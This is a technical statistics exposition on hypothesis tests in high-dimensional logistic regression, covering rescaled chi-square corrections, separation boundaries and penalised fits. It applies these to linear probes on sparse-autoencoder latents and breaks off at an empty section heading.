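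A test of all p parameters works at larger p than an estimate of one parameter does, because a simple null hypothesis specifies every parameter and leaves none to estimate. Testing one weight in a regression requires estimating the other p − 1, and errors in those estimates can bias the estimate of the weight being tested.

### Where the limit of $n^{1/2}$ comes from

Fan and colleagues proved that each estimated weight in a GLM is asymptotically normal with the textbook variance if p grows more slowly than $n^{1/2}$ and the features meet some regularity conditions. The result holds for any true weights, whether or not most of them are zero.

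The proof expands the equation that defines the MLE around the true weights. The linear term gives the normal distribution. The quadratic term involves the squared error of each example's linear predictor, which is of order $p/n$. If the contributions from all $n$ examples have the same sign, their sum is of order $p$. The random noise in the equation is of order $\sqrt n$, so the quadratic term is then negligible only if $p/\sqrt n$ tends to 0.

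*When is it worthwhile to jackknife?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2024) shows that this limit is unavoidable for a broad class of problems in which the analyst estimates one number from a p-dimensional fit. The estimate has a bias of order p/n and a standard deviation of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the bias dominates once p²/n stops shrinking. In the paper's example, which estimates a nonlinear quantity from a linear regression with 400 examples and 20 features, the bias already makes the normal approximation very inaccurate.

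Their remedy is the jackknife, which refits the model n times, leaving out one example each time. For a single weight, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\beta_j^{\,\mathrm{jack}} = \hat\beta_j - \frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\hat\beta_j^{(-i)}-\hat\beta_j\right),$$

where $\hat\beta_j^{(-i)}$ is the estimate without example *i*. Under their smoothness and tail conditions, this extends the normal approximation to any p for which $p^{3/2}/n$ tends to 0. A jackknife estimate of the variance is also consistent at that rate, though not when p is a fixed fraction of n.

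The global null is an exception to the $n^{1/2}$ limit. Every label is then a fair coin flip, so swapping the two classes turns $\hat\beta$ into $-\hat\beta$ without changing its distribution, and the estimate has no bias. The squared-error terms in the expansion are zero because the logistic curve has no curvature at a probability of one half.

### The claimed failure at $n^{2/3}$

Fan and colleagues therefore studied when the classical normal approximation breaks down under the global null. With Gaussian features, they proved that the approximation holds for each weight if p grows more slowly than $n^{2/3}$. They also claim that it fails if p grows at that rate or faster.

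The argument for failure is easiest to follow with features that are exactly orthogonal, so that $X^\top X = nI$. The equation for the MLE is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}X^\top\left(y-\tfrac12\right)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}X^\top\left(\hat\pi-\tfrac12\right).$$

Call the *j*th entry of the left-hand side $\xi_j$. It is approximately normal with variance 1/4, whatever p is. On the right-hand side, the logistic curve is $\hat\pi_i-\frac12\approx\frac{\hat\theta_i}{4}-\frac{\hat\theta_i^3}{48}$, where $\hat\theta_i$ is the fitted linear predictor. The equation becomes

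$$\xi_j = \frac{\sqrt n}{4}\hat\beta_j + r_j .$$

Without the remainder $r_j$, the estimate would be exactly as close to normal as $\xi_j$ is, with the textbook variance $4/n$. The remainder exists because the logistic curve flattens as the probability moves away from one half. Fitted linear predictors have a typical size of $2\sqrt{p/n}$, which lowers the curve's slope by an amount of order $p/n$. Fan and colleagues conclude that each $r_j$ is also of order $p/n$.

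They then argue by contradiction. Suppose that each weight is asymptotically normal with variance 4/n. By symmetry, the whole vector $\hat\beta$ should be close to p independent normal variables, and to simplify the exposition they treat this as exact. Both sides of the equation are vectors of length about $\sqrt p/2$. On the left, the error in that length is of order $\sqrt{p/n}$, which vanishes. On the right, p remainders of order p/n contribute an error of order

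$$\sqrt p\cdot\frac pn=\frac{p^{3/2}}{n},$$

which does not vanish when p grows like $n^{2/3}$. The two sides can't be equal, so they reject the assumption of normality.

### The conflict with the rescaled chi-square

Sur and colleagues instead conclude that Wilks' theorem holds for a single weight whenever p/n tends to 0, because a(κ) tends to 1 as κ tends to 0. They present this as compatible with the failure at $n^{2/3}$, arguing that the distribution of an estimate does not determine the distribution of the LRT. But they also find that the variance of the estimate returns to its classical value when p/n tends to 0. With Gaussian features, this rules out a breakdown of the estimate at $n^{2/3}$ too.

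Both arguments have a gap. Sur and colleagues prove their theorem for fixed κ as n grows, and let κ shrink only afterwards. When p grows like $n^{2/3}$, κ shrinks while n grows, and a theorem about each fixed κ doesn't automatically cover that case.

The gap on the other side is more serious. The contradiction comes from adding up errors over all p coordinates, but a p-value for one latent depends on one coordinate. The remainder there is of order p/n, which vanishes whenever p/n tends to 0. We can even estimate it. Averaging the cubic term over Gaussian-like linear predictors with variance 4κ gives $r_j\approx-\frac{\kappa}{4}\sqrt n\,\hat\beta_j$, and therefore

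$$\hat\beta_j\approx\frac{4}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\xi_j}{1-\kappa}.$$

Each weight is too large by a fraction κ. With 4,096 examples and 256 features, the vector of rescaled weights $\frac{\sqrt n}{4}\hat\beta$ has a length of about 8.5, while the classical theory predicts 8. With a million examples and 10,000 features, the length is about 50.5 and the prediction is 50. The gap in length stays at one half, as Fan and colleagues' argument requires, while the relative error in any one weight falls from 6% to 1%. The approximation that fails at $n^{2/3}$ is the joint one, which treats all p weights as independent normals with variance 4/n.

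Symmetry fills most of the gap in the other argument. Sur and colleagues' proof relies on $\hat\beta$ pointing in a uniformly random direction, which holds under the global null for every n and p. So once p is large, only the length of $\hat\beta$ could spoil the normal approximation for a single weight, and its relative error is of order κ. This argument is heuristic, but it strongly favours Sur and colleagues on the single-weight test.

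### What the simulations show

Fan and colleagues also ran simulations with n = 1,000, orthogonal features and coin-flip labels. They set p to a power of n and estimated how often the usual p-value for one weight falls below 5%. The last column below gives the rate predicted from a(κ). This prediction applies to both orthogonal and Gaussian features because the LRT and Wald statistics depend only on the space spanned by all the features and the space spanned without the tested one, and these spaces have the same distribution in both designs.

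| Growth exponent | p (approx.) | κ | Simulated rejection rate | Predicted from a(κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 25 | 0.025 | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 0.57 | 50 | 0.05 | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| 0.67 | 100 | 0.1 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.77 | 200 | 0.2 | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.87 | 400 | 0.4 | 16.6% | 17.0% |

At p = 100, which is exactly $n^{2/3}$, even the first-order rule a(κ) ≈ 1 + κ predicts 6.2%. The error grows smoothly with κ through this point, and a formula that doesn't involve $n^{2/3}$ reproduces it over the whole range.

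The simulated p-values evidently came from ordinary software output, whereas the theorems of Fan and colleagues concern a standard error evaluated at the true weights. A test using that standard error would reject about 7.8% of the time at p = 100.

The simulation's apparent breakdown near $n^{2/3}$ depends on how many p-values were tested at once. Fan and colleagues tested batches of 1,000 p-values for uniformity, and the tests began to reject around that exponent. One of them, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and a uniform one. With 1,000 p-values, it rejects at the 5% level when the gap exceeds about 0.043. The factor a(κ) implies a gap of 0.026 at 100 features and 0.058 at 200, so the test should start to reject between 100 and 200 features. With batches of 100,000 p-values, it would start at about 18 features, below even $n^{1/2}$.

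### Testing many weights at once

The rate $n^{2/3}$ does matter for an omnibus test. This test checks whether any of the p latents is related to the label by comparing the full fit with a fit in which all the weights are zero. Its classical p-value comes from a chi-square with p degrees of freedom.

Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression*, prove that for independent Gaussian features under the global null, the chi-square approximation to the omnibus LRT holds if and only if $p^{3/2}/n$ tends to 0. The approximation works when $p$ grows like $n^{1/3}$ and fails when $p$ grows like $n^{2/3}$, although $p/n$ tends to 0 in both cases.

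Their proof rewrites the statistic as a minimisation problem. Expanding its solution gives

$$2\Lambda_{\text{all}}\approx\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^2+\frac16\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^4,$$

where *g* is the projection of a vector of ones onto the space that the features span, after flipping the sign of every feature in the negative examples. The sum of squares has mean p and is close to the desired chi-square when p/n is small. Each $g_i$ is roughly normal with variance p/n, so the fourth powers add up to about 3p²/n, and the extra term is about p²/(2n).

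The first-order rule for a single weight gives the same number. If the analyst adds useless features one at a time, the *q*th feature raises the statistic by 1 + q/n on average, and summing this from q = 1 to p gives roughly p + p²/(2n).

An excess of p²/(2n) matters only in comparison with the spread of the statistic. A chi-square with p degrees of freedom has standard deviation $\sqrt{2p}$, so the excess in standard deviations is

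$$\frac{p^2/(2n)}{\sqrt{2p}}=\frac{p^{3/2}}{2\sqrt2\,n}.$$

Suppose the analyst tests $k$ of the $p$ weights together. Adding up the contributions of the last $k$ features gives an excess of about $k(p - k/2)/n$, against a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2k}$. The ratio is of order $\kappa\sqrt k$. The classical p-value is therefore accurate for one weight if $\kappa$ is small, but for all $p$ weights only if $\kappa\sqrt p=p^{3/2}/n$ is small. Each weight's statistic has the same slight upward bias in both cases, but when $k$ of them are added, the total bias grows roughly like $k$ while the noise grows only like $\sqrt k$.

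Applied to the 4,096 sentences under the global null, with tests at the 5% level, these calculations give approximately the following rejection rates.

| Latents in the regression | κ | Test of one latent | Test of all latents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1/64 | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| 256 | 1/16 | 5.8% | 10% |
| 512 | 1/8 | 6.7% | 29% |

If p grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, the error in the second column of rates stays near 10% no matter how large the dataset gets, while the error in the single-latent test shrinks to zero.

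Chardon and colleagues also give a bound that holds for any features, any true weights and any n ≥ p, even if the classes are separable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the log-likelihood ratio Λ between the best fit and the true weights is at most

$$p\log\frac{en}{p}+\log\frac1\delta .$$

An analyst could use this as a cutoff for an omnibus test with guaranteed validity, but it is much higher than the cutoff from the chi-square approximation. For 512 latents and δ = 5%, 2Λ would have to exceed about 3,159 instead of 566. They prove that the factor log(en/p) is unavoidable in the worst case, up to a constant, but that it is unnecessary for Gaussian features.

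### The same boundaries in Gaussian models

Gaussian models, where the LRT has a tractable distribution, allow sharper results. In the linear-regression setting of He, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Likelihood Ratio Test in Multivariate Linear Regression*, each example can have several outcomes. With *m* outcomes and a test of *r* coefficients per outcome, the error of the chi-square approximation in *Likelihood Ratio Test in Multivariate Linear Regression* grows with

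$$\frac{\sqrt{mr}\left(p+\frac m2-\frac r2+\frac12\right)}{n}.$$

For one outcome this is $\sqrt r\,(p-r/2+1)/n$, which has the same form as the excess derived above for logistic regression. The approximation is valid if and only if this quantity tends to 0. This requires $p/n \to 0$ when the number of tested coefficients is fixed, and $p^{3/2}/n \to 0$ when all $p$ are tested. The difference between the single and omnibus tests is therefore proved for this model.

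He, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Phase Transition of Wilk's Phenomenon*, study tests about the mean and covariance of p Gaussian variables. Portnoy had shown only that growth slower than $n^{2/3}$ is sufficient for the chi-square approximation in his setting. For a test of all p means, they prove that it is necessary as well. They also calculate the leading error of a test at level α:

$$\frac{p^2+2p}{4n\sqrt{p}}\cdot\frac{e^{-z_\alpha^2/2}}{\sqrt\pi},$$

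where $z_\alpha$ is the normal cutoff, 1.645 for α = 5%. With n = 4,096 and p = 256 this comes to 3.7 percentage points, for a rejection rate of 8.7%. Working backwards, the formula corresponds to an excess of (p² + 2p)/(2n) in the statistic, which for large p is the same as in the logistic omnibus test. The 10% in the table is a little higher mainly because the formula keeps only the first-order effect of that excess.

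For tests of the covariance matrix, He, Meng and colleagues find an earlier boundary, at p of about $n^{1/2}$. A covariance matrix has about p²/2 free entries, so k ≈ p²/2 and $\kappa\sqrt k$ is of order p²/n. In simulations of a joint test of means and covariances, with n from 100 to 5,000, the rejection rate began to rise when p reached about $n^{1/2}$ for every sample size.

### Higher-order corrections when p grows

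The Bartlett correction removes the first-order inflation. The remaining inflation is of order κ² per tested weight, so a test of *k* weights should require $\kappa^2\sqrt k$ to be small. Then p can grow up to $n^{4/5}$ when k = p, and up to $n^{2/3}$ when k ≈ p²/2. He, Meng and colleagues prove exactly these boundaries for the corrected tests of means and covariances.

In simulations of Gaussian linear regression with fixed numbers of outcomes and tested coefficients, He, Jiang and colleagues find that the correction controls the error rate even with growth exponents close to 1. It works less well in logistic regression, where the corrected rejection rate was 7.0% at κ = 0.3.

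Tang and Reid (2020), in *Modified likelihood root in high dimensions*, examine a more refined correction for a single parameter. It starts from the signed square root of the LRT statistic, $r=\mathrm{sign}(\hat\beta_j)\sqrt{2\Lambda_j}$, which is approximately standard normal in the classical theory. The modified root adds two terms:

$$r^*=r+\frac1r\log\rho+\frac1r\log\frac{z_j}{r},\qquad \rho^2=\frac{\det J(\hat\beta)}{\det J(\hat\beta_{(-j)})}.$$

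Here $z_j$ is the Wald statistic and *J* is the Fisher information for the other p − 1 weights. This is the form for exponential families, including logistic regression, and an analyst can compute it from standard software output. The term with ρ corrects for estimating the other weights, and the term with $z_j/r$ corrects for non-normality. With p fixed and continuous data, the relative error of the normal approximation falls from order $n^{-1/2}$ for *r* to order $n^{-3/2}$ for *r\**.

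Tang and Reid show that, in exponential families, the correction for the other weights is at most of order $p/\sqrt n$, while the correction for non-normality is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The difference comes from the determinants. Moving $\beta_j$ from zero to its estimate can change each of the p − 1 eigenvalues of *J* by a fraction of order $1/\sqrt n$, and log ρ sums these changes. The ordinary root can therefore become inaccurate once p reaches $n^{1/2}$, when bias from the other weights becomes important. Under the global null, the slope of the logistic curve is at its maximum and the eigenvalues barely change, so the single-weight test stays accurate well beyond that rate.

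In their simulations, the normal approximation broke down when p was about $n^{1/2}$ for *r* and $n^{2/3}$ for *r\**. They note that their rates are upper bounds that may be pessimistic for some models, and that the true breakdown points seem to depend on the model and the parameter values. They do not prove that *r\** remains more accurate than *r* as p grows. Their theory also requires p to grow more slowly than $n^{1/2}$, so it offers little assurance for a regression with 512 latents and 4,096 sentences. The rescaled chi-square is better justified there if the features are close to Gaussian and none is related to the label.

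## What changes when some features do carry signal?

An analyst who tests whether 512 latents are related to sentiment usually expects some of them to be. The global null is then false, and a(κ) is the wrong rescaling factor even for the latents unrelated to sentiment. Sur and Candès extended the theory to this case and found that the right factor depends on the true weights only through the signal strength γ, the standard deviation of the true linear predictor $x_i^\top\beta$ across examples. At γ² = 5, a classifier that used the true weights would label about 80% of examples correctly.

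### Bias, extra variance and a larger factor

Suppose the features are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and κ and γ stay fixed as n grows. Instead of the textbook limits, Sur and Candès find that

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\beta_j-\alpha_\star\beta_j)\approx N(0,\sigma_\star^2),\qquad 2\Lambda_j\xrightarrow{d}\frac{\kappa\sigma_\star^2}{\lambda_\star}\,\chi^2_1\quad\text{if }\beta_j=0.$$

The constant $\alpha_\star$ is greater than 1, so the fit overestimates the size of every real effect by the same proportion. The variance $\sigma_\star^2$ is larger than the textbook value, and the rescaling factor $\kappa\sigma_\star^2/\lambda_\star$ is greater than 1.

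They illustrate this with simulations at n = 4,000, p = 800 and γ² = 5, so κ = 0.2. Plotted against the true weights, the estimates scattered around a line of slope 1.499, where an unbiased method would give a slope of 1. They then set half of the true weights to zero and simulated 10,000 datasets. For the null features, $\sqrt n\,\hat\beta_j$ had a standard deviation of about 4.75, while the Fisher information at the true weights predicts 2.66. As under the global null, the standard errors that software reports are closer to the truth but still too small. The theory implies that they should be around 3.9 on this scale.

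The chi-square p-values for a null feature fell below 5% in 10.8% of datasets and below 0.01% in 0.136%, which is almost fourteen times the correct rate. These rates correspond to a factor of about 1.48. Without signal, the factor at κ = 0.2 is about 1.27. An analyst who used 1.27 here would still reject about 7% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level.

Signal also changes the power of a correctly calibrated test. The estimate of a real effect is 1.499 times the true value, but its standard deviation is 1.78 times the textbook value. The ratio of effect to noise is therefore 16% below its textbook value, which reduces power as much as losing about 29% of the examples would.

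### The three equations

The constants solve a system of three equations, in which ρ and the proximal operator are the same as under the global null:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{\lambda^2}{\kappa^2}\,\mathbb E\!\left[2\rho'(Q_1)\,\rho'(R)^2\right],$$

$$\mathbb E\!\left[Q_1\,\rho'(Q_1)\,\rho'(R)\right]=0,$$

$$\kappa=\mathbb E\!\left[2\rho'(Q_1)\,\frac{\lambda\rho''(R)}{1+\lambda\rho''(R)}\right].$$

Here $Q_1$ is an example's true linear predictor, signed so that a positive value favours the example's actual label. $Q_2$ is the example's score from a regression fitted without it, signed so that a positive value favours the wrong label, and $R=\mathrm{prox}_{\lambda\rho}(Q_2)$ is the same score after the example is added to the fit. $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are jointly normal with mean zero, variances $\gamma^2$ and $\alpha^2\gamma^2+\kappa\sigma^2$, and covariance $-\alpha\gamma^2$.

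The factor $2\rho'(Q_1)$ reweights this distribution, because examples are more likely to have the label that their true predictor favours.

The unknown α is the factor by which the fit inflates the true weights, and σ is the standard deviation of $\sqrt n\,\hat\beta_j$ around its inflated centre. The third unknown, λ, is the constant called *b* under the global null. It determines how much adding an example to the fit changes the prediction for that example, and it grows as the log-likelihood flattens.

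The first and third equations are the two from the no-signal case, with the reweighting added. The second equation is new and determines α. It requires the residuals to be uncorrelated with the true linear predictor, which follows because maximum likelihood makes them uncorrelated with every feature. When γ = 0, $Q_1$ is always zero, so the second equation holds automatically and the system reduces to the two equations for a(κ).

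Signal increases the factor mainly by making the fitted model overconfident. The variance of $Q_2$ is also the variance of the fitted linear predictor on new examples. In the simulation it is about 15.7, compared with 5 for the true predictor, so the fitted probabilities are much too close to 0 or 1. As under the global null, the factor equals the mean squared residual divided by the curvature per example that remains once the other weights can adjust. Both would be 0.141 if κ were negligible. At κ = 0.2, the mean squared residual falls to about 0.097, but the curvature falls further, to about 0.066, so the factor is 1.48.

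With few features per example, the signal matters much less. Expanding the three equations for small κ gives the same first-order term for the bias and for the rescaling factor:

$$\alpha_\star\approx\frac{\kappa\sigma_\star^2}{\lambda_\star}\approx1+c\,\kappa,\qquad c=\frac{-B}{2W(W+\gamma^2B)},$$

where W and B are the averages of ρ″ and of the fourth derivative of ρ over the true linear predictor. Without signal, c is 1, and at γ² = 5 it is only about 1.3. The two constants stay close at larger κ too. Sur and Candès report 1.168 and 1.166 at κ = 0.1, and the simulation at κ = 0.2 gives 1.50 and about 1.48. The bias in the weights is therefore a good guide to the error in the test. For the 512 latents, with κ = 1/8 and γ² = 5, interpolation gives a factor of about 1.22. The chi-square test would then reject about 7.7% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level, compared with 6.7% under the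 global null.

### Ten events per variable

A common rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have at least ten "events per variable", meaning ten examples of the rarer class for each feature. Sur and Candès reject the rule when there are many features, but their main simulation doesn't test it, since it has only 2.5 events per variable (2,000 events for 800 features). With balanced classes, ten events per variable means κ = 0.05. At γ² = 5, the rescaling factor is then about 1.07, so the rejection rate is about 5.8% at the 5% level and 0.017% at the 0.01% level.

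For a single test at the 5% level, the rule works fairly well at this signal strength, but it ignores γ. The error at κ = 0.05 increases with the signal, and if the features can predict the label with more than about 97% accuracy, a dataset with ten events per variable will usually have no finite estimate.

### When the estimate is infinite

Under the global null, a hyperplane can separate the two classes once κ exceeds 1/2. Signal makes separation easier, because the hyperplane needs to fit less noise. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, derive the boundary for balanced classes:

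$$h(\gamma)=\min_{t}\,\mathbb E\!\left[(tV-Z)_+^2\right].$$

Z is standard normal, and the subscript + means negative values are replaced by zero. V is the signal feature multiplied by the label, which is coded as ±1. As n grows, the probability that the estimate exists approaches 1 if κ is below h(γ) and 0 if κ is above it.

The derivation extends the cone argument. We can rotate the features so that one carries all the signal and the other p − 1 are pure noise. After the same sign flip as before, the classes are separable if some combination of the noise features, plus a multiple of the signal feature, gives every example a positive score. The cone is therefore larger than the positive orthant, because it also includes every point we can reach by adding a multiple of the signal feature. The formula gives the average squared distance from a random Gaussian vector to this cone, per example.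 A larger cone is closer, so fewer noise features are needed to reach it. If γ = 0, the signal feature doesn't help, the best *t* is 0, and the formula gives 1/2.

Solving the formula numerically gives the following boundaries.

| γ | Best possible accuracy | Boundary κ | Latents at the boundary, with 4,096 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 2,048 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.44 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.345 | 1,410 |
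| 3 | 84% | 0.27 | 1,110 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.185 | 760 |

For strong signals, the boundary κ and the lowest possible error rate both shrink in proportion to 1/γ, and κ is about 1.8 times the error rate. In a regression on 512 latents and 4,096 sentences, the classes should therefore become separable if the latents allow an accuracy above about 93%.

Probes often reach that level. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained regularised logistic probes on the hidden states of six language models. On a sentiment dataset from the Stanford treebank, the source of SST-2, accuracy at the best layer ranged from 93.2% to 94.8%. They also found that labelled hidden states are often nearly separable. An accurate probe misclassifies few examples. Those examples keep the weights finite, and a modest number of extra features can fit them by chance.

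Candès and Sur prove that the change at the boundary is abrupt, taking place within a range of κ of order $n^{-1/2}$, which is about 0.016 for 4,096 sentences. Correlations among the features don't move the boundary, but unequal class sizes do. If 90% of the labels are positive and no feature matters, the boundary is at 0.255 instead of 0.5. In simulations at n = 4,000, the estimate always existed below κ = 0.24 and never above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to other models for binary labels and to elliptical feature distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian.

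The bias $\alpha_\star$ grows without limit as κ approaches the boundary. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out that beyond the boundary, the three equations have no unique solution and the corrections of Sur and Candès don't apply.

### Correlated features

Latents are rarely independent of each other. Zhao and colleagues show that for Gaussian features with any invertible covariance matrix, $\alpha_\star$, $\sigma_\star$ and the rescaling factor stay the same, provided that γ still denotes the standard deviation of the true linear predictor. Only the spread of the individual weights changes:

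$$\frac{\sqrt n\,s_j\,(\hat\beta_j-\alpha_\star\beta_j)}{\sigma_\star}\xrightarrow{d}N(0,1).$$

Here $s_j$ is the standard deviation of feature *j* given all the other features. If two latents are near-duplicates, $s_j$ is small for both, so their weights are very noisy. Tests of these weights have little power, but the correlation doesn't make them reject true null hypotheses more often.

As under the global null, the proof replaces the features with uncorrelated combinations of them, and the weight of feature *j* becomes $s_j\beta_j$. The result holds whether the weight being tested is zero or a real effect of order $1/\sqrt n$.

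The analyst can estimate $s_j$ by linear regression of feature *j* on the others. If $\mathrm{RSS}_j$ is the residual sum of squares,

$$\hat s_j^{\,2}=\frac{\mathrm{RSS}_j}{n(1-\kappa)},\qquad P_j=2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\hat s_j\,|\hat\beta_j|}{\hat\sigma}\right)\right],$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is the corrected Wald p-value. The likelihood-ratio version doesn't need $s_j$, since it only divides 2Λ by the estimated factor.

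Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with correlated features, again at n = 4,000, p = 800 and γ² = 5. The classical Wald and likelihood-ratio p-values for a null feature fell below 5% in 10.7% and 10.8% of datasets, respectively. After correction, both rates were 5.2%, even though they estimated the constants from the data. At the 0.5% level, the correction lowered the likelihood-ratio test's rate from 2.49% to 0.68%.

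### Estimating the correction from data

The analyst knows κ but not γ, and can't estimate γ directly from the fitted weights because they are too large and too noisy. Sur and Candès instead estimate γ from the separation boundary, using a method they call ProbeFrontier. It draws random subsamples of the data, which raises κ but leaves γ unchanged, and uses a linear program to check whether each subsample is separable. It then finds the subsample size at which half of the subsamples are separable. If that size were 1,570 sentences for the 512 latents, the boundary would be at κ = 512/1,570 = 0.326, which corresponds to γ² = 5. The analyst enters this γ and the original κ = 1/8 into the three equations and divides 2Λ by the resulting factor.

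In simulations with κ = 0.1 and a true γ of 2.236, the estimates of γ averaged 2.277. The estimated factor averaged 1.168, compared with a true value of 1.166, so errors of this size in γ hardly affect the p-values.

ProbeFrontier is slow because it solves many linear programs. Yadlowsky, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *SLOE*, replace γ with a quantity that is easier to estimate, the variance of the *fitted* linear predictor on new examples:

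$$\eta^2=\alpha_\star^2\gamma^2+\kappa\sigma_\star^2.$$

The obvious estimate would refit the regression n times, leaving out one example each time, and take the variance of the predictions for the omitted examples. SLOE approximates these predictions from a single fit:

$$S_i=x_i^\top\hat\beta-\frac{h_i}{1-\hat w_ih_i}(y_i-\hat\pi_i),\qquad h_i=x_i^\top(X^\top\hat WX)^{-1}x_i,\qquad\hat w_i=\hat\pi_i(1-\hat\pi_i).$$

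The second term removes the influence of the example's own label. The variance of the $S_i$ estimates η², and solving the three equations, rewritten in terms of η, then gives the constants. Yadlowsky and colleagues prove that the estimate is consistent for Gaussian features. Computing it was about ten times faster than running ProbeFrontier on small datasets and a hundred times faster with 3,000 or more examples.

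The SLOE paper also applied its method to a genetic dataset of 10,134 people, half of them with glaucoma. The regression had 1,855 variants (κ = 0.183), of which 1,744 were randomly chosen and had no known link to the disease. The standard p-values for these 1,744 variants were skewed, while the corrected ones were close to uniform. *An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) extends the SLOE formula to other generalised linear models, without proving consistency.

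A recent method simplifies the calculation further. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) estimates λ by solving one equation in one unknown:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\hat\lambda\hat w_i}{1+\hat\lambda\hat w_i}=\kappa.$$

This is the third equation of the system, with an average over the actual examples in place of the expectation. The paper uses $\hat\lambda$ to estimate how well the fitted model will predict new data, and does not compute p-values. But the first equation of the system, divided by λ and multiplied by κ, gives the rescaling factor as

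$$\frac{\kappa\sigma_\star^2}{\lambda_\star}\approx\frac{\hat\lambda}{\kappa}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\hat\pi_i)^2.$$

Every term on the right-hand side comes from one ordinary fit, so an analyst who only wants to test null hypotheses, and doesn't need to remove bias from the estimated effects, can skip estimating γ.

### Ridge-penalised probes

All these corrections need a finite maximum-likelihood estimate, but most probes use ridge regression instead of maximum likelihood. Ridge regression subtracts a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\beta\|^2$ from the log-likelihood, which keeps the weights finite even if the classes are separable.

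Theory for the accuracy of ridge probes is more developed than theory for their p-values. Gao and colleagues adapt a system of three equations, similar to the one above, that gives the fitted direction's alignment with the true one and the amount of noise around it. The system implies that for a given signal and penalty, accuracy depends on n and p only through their ratio. In 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, they varied n and compared the observed accuracies with a predictor based on this theory, finding a median correlation of 0.90. This is encouraging for applying such theory to real hidden states, but matching a trend in accuracy is a much weaker check than matching the tail of a null distribution, and they don't test individual weights.

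An analyst can't correct the Wald statistic just by rescaling the ridge weights, because its centre can be wrong as well as its spread. Suppose again that two latents both respond to praise, and that the second adds no information beyond the first. The second latent's joint null hypothesis is true, but the ridge penalty spreads weight over correlated features, so the latent's estimated weight centres on a positive number instead of zero.

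Debiasing corrects both. Let $\tilde x_{ij}$ be the part of latent *j* that the other latents can't predict, with standard deviation $s_j$, and let $r_i=y_i-\hat\pi_i$ be the residuals of the ridge fit. The debiased weight and its test statistic are

$$\hat\beta_j^{\,d}=\hat\beta_j+\frac{\sum_i\tilde x_{ij}r_i}{n\,s_j^2\,\hat v},\qquad z_j=\frac{\sqrt n\,s_j\,\hat v\,\hat\beta_j^{\,d}}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2}},$$

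$$\hat v=\frac1n\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[\hat W-\hat WX(X^\top\hat WX+\mu I)^{-1}X^\top\hat W\right].$$

If latent *j* is null and the features are Gaussian, $\tilde x_j$ is independent of the residuals from a fit that excludes it, so the sum of their products is approximately normal with mean zero. Including $\tilde x_j$ in the fit with weight $\hat\beta_j$ lowers this sum by about $n s_j^2\hat v\hat\beta_j$. The debiased weight adds that amount back, so $z_j$ is approximately standard normal. Without a penalty, the full fit's residuals are uncorrelated with every feature, so the added term is zero and $z_j$ becomes the corrected Wald statistic of Zhao and colleagues.

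*Observable adjustments in single-index models for regularized M-estimators* (2022) develops data-based corrections of this kind for a broad class of penalised fits, including penalised logistic regression. The main practical difficulty is that the analyst must know how each latent depends on the others. When p is well below n, the analyst can estimate this by linear regression on the labelled sentences. When p exceeds n, that no longer works, but these relationships don't involve the labels, so the analyst can estimate them from a large amount of unlabelled text. The argument above also treats the penalty as fixed, whereas researchers usually choose it by accuracy on held-out data, as Gao and colleagues do.

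Another option is to change the penalty. Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2023), in *Diaconis-Ylvisaker prior penalized likelihood*, study one that amounts to moving each label toward 1/2:

$$y_i^*=c\,y_i+\frac{1-c}{2},\qquad 0<c<1.$$

One suggested choice is c = 1/(1 + κ). For the 512 latents this is 8/9, so positive sentences get the label 0.944 and negative ones 0.056. The analyst then fits an ordinary logistic regression to the new labels. The estimate is always finite, because the loss grows without bound as any fitted probability approaches 0 or 1.

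This penalty is better suited to testing than ridge because it depends on the weights only through the linear predictor, so replacing correlated features with uncorrelated combinations doesn't change the fit. Zhao and colleagues' argument then applies, and a null latent's weight centres on zero even if the latent is correlated with informative ones. Sterzinger and Kosmidis derive adjusted Wald and likelihood-ratio tests that work well beyond the separation boundary. Their proof also fills in a step missing from Sur and Candès's analysis of maximum likelihood.

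Their theorems cover only models without an intercept, although nearly every probe has one. Sterzinger (2026) removes this restriction in *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis-Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept* and allows Gaussian features with any mean and any invertible covariance. The paper proves the limits for the intercept and the weights and derives adjusted Wald statistics from them. It also gives a consistent estimator of the signal strength. The analyst needs this estimator because ProbeFrontier breaks down near the boundary and SLOE can fail to identify the signal strength under this penalty. For the likelihood-ratio test, the paper identifies the likely rescaling factor but leaves part of the proof open.

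The newest work on standardised test statistics for ridge concerns linear models. *Inference in High-Dimensional Time Series Regression Models* (2026) proves that debiased ridge weights, divided by their estimated standard errors, are asymptotically normal in time series regressions. For a logistic probe on separable data, the adjusted Wald test with shifted labels currently has the most complete theory if the features are Gaussian.

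## Does the theory hold for real activations, which are nonlinear, sparse and dependent?

The rescaled chi-square assumes that the features are Gaussian, the logistic model is correct, and the examples are independent draws. Sparse-autoencoder latents are not Gaussian, since they are zero on most inputs and positive on the rest. Their relationship to sentiment may not be logistic, and researchers often take many tokens from the same prompt, which makes the examples dependent. The Gaussian assumption matters less than it seems to, but violating either of the others can invalidate a p-value even when the regression has only a few features.

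### Discrete features

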